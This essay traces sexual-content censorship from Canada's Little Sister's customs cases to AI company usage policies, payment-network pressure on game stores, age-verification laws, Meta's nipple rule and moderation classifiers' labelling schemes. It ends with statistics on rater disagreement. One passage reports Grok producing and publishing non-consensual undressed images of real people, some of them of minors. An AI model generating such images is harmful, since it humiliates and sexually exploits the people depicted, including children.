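The trial lasted 40 days and included testimony from 33 witnesses, according to Utne Reader's *Savage Customs*. The evidence covered 338 titles bound for Little Sister's that officers had detained or banned. In January 1996 Justice Kenneth Smith found that Customs had made so many mistakes with the shop's orders that the causes must be systemic. Much of the gay erotica it had banned was not obscene. General bookshops rarely had such trouble, and some stocked titles that Customs had barred Little Sister's from importing.

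The shop imported items that its managers knew Customs had already banned, according to a paper written for the Department of Justice Canada (1995). This might explain the extra attention, since an inspector could reasonably open more parcels from an importer with that record. But many of the earlier bans were wrong, so Customs was using its own mistakes as grounds for suspicion, and closer inspection would then produce more mistakes.

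Customs can wrongly stop a much larger share of one shop's harmless books than another's just by inspecting its parcels more often. The share wrongly stopped is the share inspected multiplied by the error rate among the harmless books inspected. At Vancouver's mail centre, officers examined at most about a tenth of the items. Suppose they judge every shop's books by the same standard and misjudge 5% of the harmless ones they open from each. An ordinary shop then loses about 0.5% of its harmless books, while a shop whose parcels are all opened loses 5%, about ten times as many.

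### The Supreme Court's decision in 2000

Smith declared that Customs had violated the shop's rights to free expression and equality, but he left the law in force. The government accepted his declaration, but the shop appealed because it wanted the courts to strike down the law. The case reached the Supreme Court of Canada.

In *Little Sisters Book & Art Emporium v. Canada* (2000), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that Customs officials had treated Little Sister's unconstitutionally. Justice Binnie, writing for six of them, found that Customs had targeted the shop without any evidence that gay and lesbian erotica was more likely to be obscene than heterosexual erotica. The government had not suggested that shops selling hard-core heterosexual pornography faced the same blanket surveillance. Some of what Little Sister's sold was on display in the Vancouver Public Library,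 but little of those shops' stock was.

Binnie still upheld almost all of the legislation. Its wording did not distinguish between gay and straight material, and he saw nothing in it that required or encouraged officers to do so. He contrasted the case with *Morgentaler*, the 1988 decision that struck down Canada's abortion law, where Parliament had written the unworkable procedure into the statute. Here Parliament had left the details to the government, which could have issued regulations, trained its staff and set deadlines, but had not. He admitted that the damage to the shop far exceeded any benefit to Canadian society, but held that the law should be judged by how it would work if officials administered it well.

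The Court upheld one provision only in part. Customs had made importers prove that their goods were not obscene, and the government did not defend this requirement. The Court ruled that whoever alleges obscenity must prove it.

Binnie also declined, "with some hesitation", to order specific reforms. The evidence was six years old, and the government told the Court that Customs had since fixed its problems.

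Three judges dissented in part. Justice Iacobucci wrote that the legislation lacked the most basic procedures for deciding fairly whether a book was obscene, and that officers had neither the time nor the training to do so. Because of the long record of wrongful seizures, he would have struck down the tariff code that banned obscene imports and left Parliament to write a better one. But he accepted the *Butler* test, which all nine judges thought applied equally to everyone.

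### The test, the statute or the officials

The shop's lawyers had argued that a court should treat the statute as one of the causes of chronic abuse. Justice Finch, who dissented in the lower appeal court, agreed. In his view, a standard that officers could not apply without a memorandum or special training was too imprecise for them to use, even if it was clear enough for a criminal court. In *A Plumber with Words*, Latimer and Berger (2022) similarly argue that courts should regard systemic abuse as a "latent" defect in the law. Their argument has practical force because a ruling against officials leaves the next importer to prove the same abuse again.

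Critics also objected to *Butler* itself, predicting that judges would simply call gay sex "degrading" where they had once called it indecent. Finch noted that the research behind *Butler* seemed to concern only heterosexual and child pornography. The government filed a written opinion from the psychologist Neil Malamuth that pornography for gay audiences could have similar effects, but he did not testify, and the appeal court's majority thought it unnecessary to settle the point. Smith accepted that any ban on depicting sexual practices would affect gay people more, because such depictions matter more in their culture, but he did not consider that discrimination.

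Maladministration explains most of what happened to Little Sister's. The harm test cannot have started the shop's troubles, which began years before *Butler*, as MacKinnon and the feminist writer Andrea Dworkin pointed out in 1994 when opponents blamed their ideas for the seizures. The memorandum also supports this explanation, since for two years officers followed a rule stricter than the government's own lawyers thought the law allowed. And if the wording of the test had been the main problem, officers would probably have stopped a banned title no matter which shop ordered it.

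Better training for customs officers would not have changed the ruling in the Glad Day customs case. The judge had lawyers' arguments, time to read and the Supreme Court's new opinion, and he still treated casual sex between consenting men as harmful. A stricter requirement to prove harm might have changed the ruling. The Supreme Court moved in that direction in 2005 for the related offence of indecency. It dropped the community's tolerance from the test and required prosecutors to prove harm or a significant risk of it.

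The best way to separate the two explanations would be to give the same decision-makers gay and straight material matched for explicitness and violence, without telling them who ordered it. Any remaining gap in their decisions would come from the standard or the people applying it rather than from extra inspections. Neither court had such a comparison.

Little Sister's said that the seizures continued after 2000 and asked for public money in advance to pay for a second lawsuit, which might have shown whether administrative reform had worked. In *Little Sisters Book and Art Emporium v. Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada refused by seven votes to two. Binnie, who in 2000 had trusted officials to reform, dissented. A news report, Xtra's *Little Sister’s declares defeat in the wake of 7-2 Supreme Court ruling*, put gay and lesbian material at 70% of the border agency's seizures. That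 is a striking share for a small part of the book trade, but nobody can calculate a rate of wrongful seizure from it without knowing how much of each kind of material was imported and inspected.

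## Who writes the rules that AI filters apply

Canadian customs officers worked from an internal memorandum, but a statute governed the memorandum, and Little Sister's could eventually take the officers to court. Most of the rules that AI filters enforce are private documents. A company can change its rules overnight, and a user who objects can complain to the company or go elsewhere.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) cover what customers may do with its products, while its *Model Spec* (2025) covers how its models should respond. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies across its products, and its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* add detail for its chatbot. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, now issues its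 policy under the name SpaceXSI (2026). Meta's *Adult nudity and sexual activity* instead governs what people post on Facebook and Instagram, including pictures they made with AI.

| Company | Banned | What adults may have | Exceptions | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sexual content about minors; non-consensual intimate content; erotica | Love scenes that stop short of explicit detail | Science, history, news, art and "other contexts" | "Erotica", "artistic", "appropriate" |
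| Anthropic | Sex acts, fetishes, fantasies, incest, bestiality, erotic chats; non-consensual imagery; sexualising minors | Nothing sexual that the policy names | None in the section on explicit content | "Fetishes", "fantasies", "erotic" |
| Google | Sexually explicit or erotic content; depictions of sexual assault; non-consensual imagery | Nothing explicit unless Google makes an exception | Possible for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work | "Explicit", "erotic" |
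| xAI | Sexualised images of real people; pornographic likenesses; sexualising children | Sexual material about invented adults, which no clause forbids | None listed | "Pornographic", "intimate or sexual context" |
| Meta | Visible genitals, anuses and female nipples; sexual activity | Images that fit an exception, some of them behind a warning or age limit | Breastfeeding, protest, medicine, education, "real world art" | Who counts as female |

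OpenAI's usage policies don't stop adults from asking ChatGPT for erotica, but its Model Spec limits what the model should write. In one example, a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model should write it without the explicit details. The model should answer a blunt question about what happens during intercourse. It may also translate or correct an explicit passage the user has already written, because OpenAI reasons that this adds little risk. Only OpenAI, not the companies that build products on its models, can switch off the erotica rule.

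Google defines explicit content partly by its purpose, giving the example of material made for "pornography or sexual gratification". Anthropic used to ban "content meant for sexual gratification" and listed descriptions of sex as examples. Its current policy no longer refers to purpose but still lists sexual acts. Under that policy, a novelist's restrained love scene might count as depicting intercourse, and a psychologist's summary of research on sexual fantasies is certainly "related to" them, though neither is meant to arouse anyone. Anthropic's models may well help with both. The company warns that when its real-time safeguards block an output, this does not necessarily mean the user broke the policy.

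Google has also made its exceptions for art and education less firm. Its earlier *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* excluded work with a scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purpose from the ban on explicit content. Now Google "may make exceptions" for such work. When it rewrote the policy, Google said that it was not changing how it enforced the rules, and described the new wording as allowing exceptions. For sexual content, though, the new wording puts artistic work under the ban unless Google grants an exception.

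*Miller* required legislatures to define the sexual conduct they banned. Companies have no such duty, and the doctrine against vague laws applies only to governments. Google writes that "context matters" for sexual content in Gemini and that it weighs several factors. That approach is sensible, but it does little to help writers predict what will get through.

On paper, none of the four AI developers treats gay and straight sex differently, which is a clear improvement on the Post Office of 1960. Any unequal treatment would have to come from how somebody applies words such as "erotic" and "fetish" to actual stories and pictures. A cautious reader like Eric Julber, the lawyer for *ONE*, could apply them more strictly to two men than to a man and a woman.

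### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI's standard has changed several times. Brown (2024) reported in *Reason* magazine that OpenAI's models were to avoid anything unsuitable for "a professional setting", though the company was exploring NSFW content for adults. The workplace is an odd source for a community standard, because people readily accept novels at home that they would not read aloud at work. The standard makes more sense for a business that wants a chatbot to serve its customers. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2024), an American campaign group, objected to allowing any NSFW content.

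In February 2025 OpenAI relaxed the rule and presented the change as a move away from "AI paternalism", according to Fortune (2025). The new text, as quoted by Slashdot, excused sexual material in "creative" contexts. The October 2025 version uses "artistic" instead. Few people would deny that amateur erotic fiction is creative, but courts have struggled for a century with whether it is artistic.

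That October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that verified adults would be able to get erotica starting in December. The company delayed the feature twice. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relied on a *Financial Times* report.

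The objections were partly about children. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's advisory board on well-being unanimously opposed the mode, and that the age check misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. It also reports that 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so roughly 12 million would have got through if that error rate held for all of them. An age check can also mistake adults for teenagers and give them the stricter filter, so reducing one error may increase the other.

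The mode has not come back. In September 2026 the restrictions remained and there was still no launch date, according to the Brazilian newspaper article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026). The usage policies that took effect on 20 November do not mention one. OpenAI did launch a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 in August, with tighter limits on explicit content (Elgan, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, 2026).

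### App stores and card networks

Smaller companies often have to follow a larger company's rules. In Scene One's *Content Filter Policy for AI Writing Assistant*, the makers of an app for novelists explain that they allow almost any story, but their AI supplier does not and could cut them off. They can't tell users exactly what counts as too sexual because the decision isn't theirs and will change. They expect romance and erotica authors to notice the restrictions most.

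Apple has similar power over any company that needs an iPhone app. Its rules for developers ban explicit material "intended to stimulate erotic rather than aesthetic or emotional feelings", though a love scene can stimulate all three. Apple removed the blogging site Tumblr from its store in November 2018 after child sexual abuse images got past the site's filters. Tumblr already prohibited those images, but a month later it banned nearly all adult content, including what it called "female-presenting nipples", and used classifiers to find it. Tumblr's managers had other reasons for the ban, and Apple had not publicly demanded it.

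Payment companies have even more direct power, because a shop that cannot take cards loses most of its sales. Mastercard's rules forbid the sale of images that are "patently offensive" and lack "serious artistic value", and of anything else Mastercard considers unacceptable to sell under its name. Much of this wording matches the *Miller* test, but the rules leave out political and scientific value, and Mastercard makes the final decision instead of a jury.

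In the summer of 2025 that rule helped to change what people could find in two large video game shops. The dispute began with *No Mercy*, a game featuring rape and incest. After protests, its developer withdrew it in April from Steam, the largest shop for computer games. One of the protesting groups was Collective Shout, an Australian organisation that campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls. In July it published an open letter asking Mastercard, Visa, PayPal and other payment companies to stop serving sites that sold such games.

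Within about a week, Valve, which owns Steam, barred developers from publishing content that might violate the standards of Valve's payment processors, the card networks or their banks, "in particular, certain kinds of adult only content". Valve did not say which kinds, so a developer would have had to look up several other companies' rules and guess how they applied. Valve also removed a batch of games, many of them about incest.

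Itch.io, a smaller shop popular with independent developers, went further later that month. It removed all its adult pages, thousands of them, from search and browsing, saying it had to act too quickly to warn anyone. Most of the pages stayed up, so this was closer to downranking than to removal, but developers can't sell games that nobody can find. Gay and transgender developers complained that their work had disappeared along with the games Collective Shout had objected to. Itch.io later restored free adult works to its listings while it looked for a payment processor that would handle the paid ones.

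Mastercard said in August that it had not reviewed any game or required any restriction on game sites, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that it had made the same argument about legality to its payment processors, which rejected it and cited Mastercard's rule about damage to the brand. Both accounts can be true, because a card network writes a broad rule, a processor interprets it cautiously to avoid a penalty, and a shop interprets the processor's demands more cautiously still. A developer on Itch.io had lost most of an audience without any one company admitting to the decision, whereas a publisher in the 1950s could sue the postmaster.

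Valve and Itch.io sell games, and nothing suggests that they used a classifier to choose what to remove. Civitai, a site where people share models for making AI images, had faced the same pressure from payment companies earlier that year. In response, it banned several kinds of extreme content in April, but its card processor dropped it the next month anyway. Civitai blamed a policy of treating AI sites as high-risk if they allowed adult material, even legal material. It then banned models built to imitate real people, citing new laws. That ban also removed harmless likenesses, but it is much easier to defend than the removals at Itch.io, because people had used such models to make pornography of women without their consent.

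### Age checks and consent

Legislators have mostly focused on children seeing pornography and people appearing in it without consent. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The law's definition of such material adapts the *Miller* obscenity test to minors, and the body parts it lists include "the nipple of the female breast". A site close to the one-third threshold therefore has a reason to delete borderline material. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, considered the burden on adults incidental. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have required Texas to show that it could not protect children in a way that burdened adults less.

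In Britain, the Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" age checks on pornography since July 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to a tenth of its worldwide revenue. The Act also requires companies to have regard to free expression, a much vaguer duty than checking ages. The Act defines pornography as material produced solely or mainly for sexual arousal. Google uses similar wording, as does Stripe, a large payment processor that refuses business in content "designed for the purpose of sexual gratification".

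This test is fairer than thematic obscenity, but a filter must infer the purpose from the words or picture alone, and people make very similar pictures for very different purposes.

Consent is even harder to see in an image, as the case of Grok shows. In July 2025 xAI released an image and video tool with a "spicy" mode that removed protections against adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. The following winter, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it published the results. Common Sense Media (2026), an American group that rates technology for families, found that Grok's sexual deepfakes mainly showed women and girls and that some were illegal child sexual abuse material.

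Governments objected to Grok's sexual images on different grounds. The French government called the content "clearly illegal" and pointed to the lack of consent, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). This objection concerns harm to the person pictured, so it would not apply if that person had agreed to the image. Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok because they considered pornographic material unacceptable, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They were enforcing decency, and consent would presumably have made no difference to them.

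xAI's first response was to charge for the tool. From 9 January, Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports, users of X needed a subscription to make images with Grok, though the separate Grok app remained free. Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. Two days later the company announced that it had stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). As described, the block does not depend on who is asking. A woman who wants to brighten her own beach photograph cannot do so either, which is a small loss beside the harm the block was meant to stop.

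xAI changed its written rule later. It had already banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", but a picture of a colleague in a bikini is arguably not pornography, however humiliating it is to her. In July 2026 ConductAtlas first recorded a more specific clause, which bans undressing real people or altering their image to put them in "an intimate or sexual context". Grok kept its other adult features, and in its privacy policy of October 2026, which ConductAtlas also tracks, xAI warns that modes a user deliberately selects may include "sexual situations".

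X also changed its terms for British users, adding the phrase "content harmful to children" seven times. Open Terms Archive found that most of the changes concerned shielding children from sensitive material. That is a reasonable aim, but the scandal was about Grok depicting people, some of them children, in such material.

British ministers said in January that they would bring into force a law, already passed by Parliament, that makes it an offence to create intimate images of adults without their consent. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), dated that month, describes the company's process. The 48-hour deadline is short because these images spread fast. But the Act gives people whose posts are removed no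 formal way to contest a false report, and it protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, so companies have good reason to delete in doubtful cases.

### Why companies choose strict rules

Fear of fines is only part of why companies filter sexual content. An image generator that sexualises a child, even occasionally, does lasting harm, and OpenAI treats sexual content about minors as the one category that its models must never produce in any context. In November 2026 the company released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Few critics of over-blocking object to any of this. They usually complain that companies also cite child protection to justify removing adults' pictures of themselves.

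Meta explains in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* that it removes sexual imagery by default to prevent people from sharing non-consensual or underage content. A reviewer looking at a picture of a naked stranger usually can't tell whether she or a former boyfriend posted it, or whether she is seventeen. Removing all such pictures avoids the need to guess, but it places much of the burden of protecting others on the women who posted their own pictures.

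Some users also don't want to see nudity, and advertisers don't want to appear next to it. Meta's rule for advertisements, *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, refers to the "varying cultural sensitivities" of viewers in different countries. It bans nudity in ads even where an ordinary post could show it, along with "near nudity" and close-ups of breasts or buttocks, with certain exceptions for art and health. A company with one rule for the whole world and customers in strict places will tend to write the rule for the strict places, which is the outcome Justice Brennan feared from local obscenity standards. Users in more relaxed countries lose little by missing a few advertisements, but Meta's rules for ordinary posts are global too.

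### Meta's rule on female nipples

Meta's rules have treated men's and women's chests differently for more than a decade. In 2015 Facebook removed "some images of female breasts if they include the nipple" but always allowed images of breastfeeding and mastectomy scars, according to Quartz's *Facebook redefines nudity to exclude breastfeeding shots*. Today Meta bans visible female nipples except in breastfeeding, protest and certain other contexts. The ban covers AI-generated and other digital images, whether or not they look like photographs, but Meta makes an allowance for "real world art". So Meta would apparently allow a photograph of an oil painting of a nude woman but remove a digital drawing of the same nude.

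Suppose a man and a woman each post a topless holiday photograph from the same beach. A filter that applies Meta's rule perfectly will leave his up and remove hers. Its false positive rate for such photographs would be 0% for men and 100% for women under a standard that allowed both.

The rule came before the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions independently, in a case about two Instagram posts. An American couple, one transgender and the other non-binary, had posted a picture of themselves in 2021 and another in 2022. Sightengine, a company that sells image moderation, describes them as bare-chested with their nipples covered. The text discussed transgender healthcare and pointed to a fundraiser for surgery to give one of them a flatter chest. After automated alerts, user reports and several reviews, Meta removed both posts for sexual solicitation, apparently because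 they combined breasts with a request for money.

The couple appealed, and Meta restored the posts before the Board considered the case, admitting that it had removed them in error, according to the Miami Herald. The removals plainly misapplied the solicitation rule. In January 2023 the Board formally overturned both decisions. It also criticised the nudity rule, because it thought the errors came from a deeper problem in how Meta treats bodies.

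The Board objected mainly that the rule assumes everyone is visibly male or female. A moderator must quickly decide a person's sex from their chest to know whether the nipple is allowed. For transgender, non-binary and intersex people, there may be no right answer. The exceptions, which the Board called "extensive and confusing", make the rule harder to apply. One covers surgery to change the appearance of the chest, so moderators sometimes had to judge the extent of someone's scars. The Board added that the rule restricts women's expression more than men's, and that it has a greater effect on women in places where going bare-chested is traditional. Meta's *Community Standards* apply worldwide, with no exemption for those places.

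The Oversight Board recommended that Meta govern nudity without discriminating by sex or gender, using "clear criteria that respect international human rights standards" (quoted in BetaNews' *Oversight Board recommends Meta change its policies*). It did not specify the criteria, so Meta could comply by allowing everyone's nipples or, in theory, by banning everyone's. The Board also wanted the possible harms studied first, since a looser rule could make it easier to share pictures of women against their will.

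That risk is the best defence of the present rule. People share topless pictures of women to humiliate them far more often than they do topless pictures of men, so sex is some guide to which images are dangerous. But it is a very rough one, because it catches every woman who posts a topless picture of herself, and it was no help to the couple on Instagram. Meta welcomed the decision and said that it was constantly evaluating its policies, but female nipples are still on its list.

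Other companies draw the same line. Adobe counts a "female breast with nipple" as nudity on the grounds that people would ordinarily cover it in public. JanitorAI, a site for AI characters, does not allow nipples on breasts, even if the character is a dragon.

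## How a rule becomes labels, and who does the labelling

Before a program can enforce a ban on "sexually suggestive" pictures, somebody has to break that phrase into classes. People or other models then sort examples into the classes, and a classifier learns from the sorted examples. Many sites instead buy a classifier from a company such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Hive, or download a free one, and so adopt its makers' idea of what is sexual.

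### From "suggestive" to a checklist

Amazon's image-moderation service, Rekognition, used to have a class called "Suggestive". In February 2024, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced a new version with 26 more labels and a third level of detail (AWS, 2024). According to AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response*, "Swimwear or Underwear" and "Non-Explicit Nudity of Intimate parts and Kissing" replaced the old class. The nearest equivalent of the old label "Sexual Situations" is now "Kissing on the Lips". The new names mostly describe what is in the picture, so a customer can, for example, allow swimwear and block kissing, but Amazon still decided to include kissing in the list of things to moderate.

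Hive, another seller of moderation software, kept the word "suggestive" and defined it by a list. In Hive's *Visual Moderation*, the class covers shirtless men, anyone wearing only swimwear or underwear, and kissing with visible tongue. Yoga pants and kissing without tongue count as clean. Annotators who follow the list don't have to decide for themselves whether a picture is suggestive. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports that the social network Bluesky automates its sexual labels through Hive. The paper also reports that AI models flagged far more posts than people did when the models had only short descriptions of Bluesky's labels. Adding detailed rules, including Hive's, roughly halved the flagging. So a checklist can reduce over-blocking, even if one disagrees with some of its entries.

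Google's terms are looser, and someone still has to decide, for example, which poses are lewd. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists five categories: adult, racy, medical, violence and spoof. Google Cloud says that racy pictures may include "skimpy or sheer clothing", covered nudity, close-ups of sensitive body areas and "lewd or provocative poses", and that the list is not complete.

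The German broadcaster DW used this class to study Google's image search. Its *'Racy' women on Google image search* (2021) reports that the software tagged 41 of 100 results for "Brazilian women" as racy but only 9 of 100 for the same phrase in Portuguese. DW called any such definition subjective, though its reporters checked the tagged pictures by hand and thought the results useful. The results show that the two searches returned very different pictures, but not whether Brazilians would have called those 41 racy.

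OpenAI's public service now returns only two sexual categories for text, one of them for content involving minors, but the company once published a finer scheme. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), a paper by its researchers, divides sexual content into four levels: material involving minors, other acts that could be illegal, legal erotica, and non-erotic material such as sex education. Only the last is acceptable under this scheme. The researchers argue that subcategories like these can greatly reduce disagreement among labellers. Instructions printed in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) even specify that elves, angels and Bigfoot count as people and a unicorn as an animal, presumably because this decides whether a fantasy story is labelled erotica or bestiality.

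Microsoft grades sexual content by severity as safe, low, medium or high. NudeNet, a free program from the developer notai-tech, has 18 labels for faces and body parts but none for actions.

| System | Classes for sexual material | Where the sex of the body matters | What it does with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google SafeSearch | "Adult", "racy" | Not in the written definitions | Separate "medical" score |
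| Amazon Rekognition | Explicit; non-explicit nudity and kissing; swimwear or underwear | Female nipples are explicit, male nipples are not | Marks animated or illustrated images |
| Microsoft | Four levels of severity | Not in the written definitions | Treats education and medicine as safe in text; grades nudity in art |
| OpenAI | "Sexual", "sexual/minors" | Not in the written definitions | Excludes sex education and wellness |
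| NudeNet | Body parts, covered or exposed | Separate labels for breasts, genitals and faces | No class |

The scores also don't all measure the same thing. Hive and OpenAI return the model's confidence that an item fits a class, whereas Microsoft's levels indicate how strong the content is. A photograph of a shirtless man could score 0.99 for "suggestive" on Hive's scale simply because it clearly fits the definition. A platform would be wrong to read that score as "extremely suggestive". OpenAI tells developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block.

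### Bodies and contexts

Amazon and Hive both distinguish male from female nipples, as Meta does. Hive puts a visible female nipple in its strongest general class, with genitals and sex acts, and a shirtless man in the milder one. It also offers separate classes for cleavage, bras, panties and miniskirts. The cleavage and panties classes exclude men. Hive says many customers don't moderate on such narrow classes individually, and some will use them to allow swimwear that a broader class would catch. But Hive's classes make it much easier to restrict women's clothing than men's.

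NudeNet has the same imbalance. It has labels for covered female breasts and covered female genitals but no equivalents for men, so a site could use it to block images of women whose breasts are covered by ordinary clothes. Labels like these also require someone to assign a sex to each body, a difficulty the Oversight Board found in Meta's rule.

Context is harder to turn into a class. NudeNet's labels for a topless woman would be the same in a clinic, at a beach or on a pornographic film set. Sightengine's *Nudity Detection* lists classes for the surroundings, such as "sea, lake, pool". A customer could use them to be more lenient about beach photographs, although people also make pornography on beaches.

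Vendors treat art unevenly. Hive's main class for explicit material includes textbook illustrations of genitals. Hive also sells a class that excludes classical paintings, sculptures and medical diagrams, but customers have to know to choose it. Microsoft's image levels put "nudity in artwork" at low, "soft nudity in artwork" at medium and "sex in artwork" at high. Unlike the *Miller* test, these levels make no exception for serious artistic value.

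For text, Microsoft counts medicine as a safe context, but it also lists medical diagnoses and personal accounts of sexual problems and trauma under low severity. Its example of a low-severity sentence is a remark about soft pyjamas that make the speaker feel sexy. If a customer sets the threshold at "low", the filter flags all of these. Microsoft's guide calls that setting the "least restrictive", which must be a mistake, since it flags the most.

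### Who labels, and with what instructions

OpenAI trained its moderation model on de-identified real-world data, synthetic examples and expert annotations. It does not say who the experts are or where they live. Academic researchers usually describe their annotators in more detail.

In *Towards Harmful Erotic Content Detection through Coreference-Driven Contextual Analysis* (2023), three people marked each sentence as sexual or non-sexual, and the majority decided the label. The researchers chose people who knew the language well and had done similar work, and shuffled the sentences to keep context from influencing the labels. Labelling sentences this way resembles judging a book by isolated passages, which American courts stopped doing in 1957, though a label on one sentence doesn't decide how the whole story is judged.

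Labelling instructions can decide whether nudity counts as sexual before an annotator sees any pictures. In *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026), which tests ways of suppressing sexual output from image generators, raters scored explicitness from 1 to 5. A 4 meant "strong sexual content or clear nudity", so an annotator would have to give a nude life-drawing model a 4 even if they saw nothing sexual in the picture. The researchers then averaged three people's scores, which gives one dissenting rater more influence than a majority vote would. Scores of 2, 2 and 5 average 3, even though two of the three raters saw only mild suggestiveness.

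Some projects use AI models instead of human labellers for much of this work. *ProGuard* (2025) describes a safety model whose makers labelled images by a majority vote of three AI models, and text by a majority vote of three others. Such a vote is cheap and repeatable, but three models can all miss the same things, and none of them belongs to a community in the sense used in obscenity law.

The most useful study of human raters is Google's *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), which built a collection called DIVE from 1,000 AI-generated pictures and their prompts. The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and removed the careless ones. The remaining 637 were spread almost evenly over 30 groups defined by two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pictures, which took 37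 minutes on average, and received $22.50.

After a tutorial, the raters used five-point scales to judge how harmful or offensive they found each picture and how harmful others would find it. They could skip any picture. The task included five harmless pictures, such as a photograph of an Irish dog, to check that the raters were paying attention.

This panel is far more varied than most, but it is not a sample of the public. Everyone lived in the United States or Britain, spoke fluent English, had at least a technical or community college education and had agreed in advance to see harmful material. People who refuse such work may be less tolerant than those who accept it, as with the volunteers who watched pornography for Linz and Donnerstein. The "South Asian" group also included Southeast Asians, and the "East Asian" group included people from the Middle East. The study did not compare raters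 by religion or sexual orientation, which would matter a great deal in judging pictures of two men kissing.

### How much people disagree

Annotators can agree about sexual content only slightly more than they would by guessing. The annotators in *Sex, drugs, and violence* (2016) sorted passages of text on a scale resembling film ratings. Their agreement on sexual content was 0.13 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One level of the scale combined two different standards, covering text unsuitable for "children or a professional setting".

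The Bluesky study reached far higher agreement. Two of its researchers labelled 4,000 posts independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two scored 0.813 on a similar statistic that covers all kinds of harm. But they were colleagues working from one rulebook, so their agreement shows that they applied the rule consistently and is little evidence of whether the site's users would accept it. Even models given the same full policy disagreed over degree, with one often choosing "porn" where another chose "sexual" or "figurative", Bluesky's label for sexual cartoons.

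Rastogi and colleagues measured agreement of only 0.24 in DIVE, but they had favoured pictures that divided earlier raters, so raters would disagree less about ordinary pictures. To compare groups, they used the probability that a random member of one group gives a higher harm score than a random member of another, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
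| Women above men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black raters above white raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Ages 18–27 above ages 44 and over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These differences are small, and they cover sexual, violent and stereotyped pictures together. They shrink when raters are asked what other people would think, perhaps because the raters are then all guessing about the same public.

For the 300 sexually explicit pictures, the researchers simulated the small panels that companies often use. They drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else, repeated this 100 times, and picked out the pictures that one panel rated "unsafe" and the other "safe" in at least half of the draws. In each category of harm, women's panels flagged 9 to 14 pictures that men's panels passed. For the explicit category, that is under 5% of the pictures. Age made no large difference in that category, but panels of South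 Asian raters flagged several explicit pictures that others passed. Ethnic differences were clearest for stereotypes, where Black, Latin American and South Asian panels each flagged 24 to 28 pictures that the rest passed.

DIVE gives only modest support to the idea that a panel's demographic make-up determines what counts as sexual. Its raters also answered a question about harm. Someone can find a picture very sexual but harmless, or object to one of a "woman in maid outfit" (one of the prompts) because it is demeaning.

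Raters from similar backgrounds may agree more easily. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked women and non-binary users of social media to rate 1,200 AI-generated pictures of people, with three raters per picture. They report that agreement was high and that raters found the pictures of non-binary people more sexualised than the others. Judging by DIVE, most men would probably have given similar answers, but including them might have changed the ratings of some borderline pictures.

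There is much less evidence about how countries differ. *CulturalFrames* (2025) compared how people in ten countries rated AI-generated pictures and found differences by gender and age within countries, but its raters judged how well a picture matched a prompt, not whether it was sexual. The gap is serious because companies sell one set of labels worldwide. Microsoft, for example, trained and tested its text filter in eight languages and warns that false positive rates may vary in others.

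One possible shortcut is to have a model imitate raters from different groups. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small version of Google's Gemma. Its scores barely correlated with people's (0.02) until the prompt described a rater's gender, age and ethnicity, when the correlation rose to 0.23. But only the second prompt explained that 0 meant safe and 4 very unsafe, so some or all of the improvement may have come from that explanation.

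### What a majority vote does to a minority

Suppose that one potential rater in ten comes from a community that sees a certain picture as not sexual at all. It might show traditional dress that leaves the chest bare. Each of the other raters calls it sexual with probability 0.7. A rater picked at random then says "sexual" with probability p = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If five random raters vote independently, the chance that at least three say "sexual" is

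10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ ≈ 0.73.

If half the raters come from the community, p falls to 0.35 and the chance of a "sexual" label falls to about 24%, even though the picture and the instructions stay the same.

Hiring more raters from the first pool would make matters worse for the community. With 101 votes instead of five, the picture gets the label more than 99% of the time, because a larger sample reflects the pool's majority more reliably. Reserving one of the five seats for a member of the community doesn't help much, because at least three of the other four raters would outvote that member about 65% of the time.

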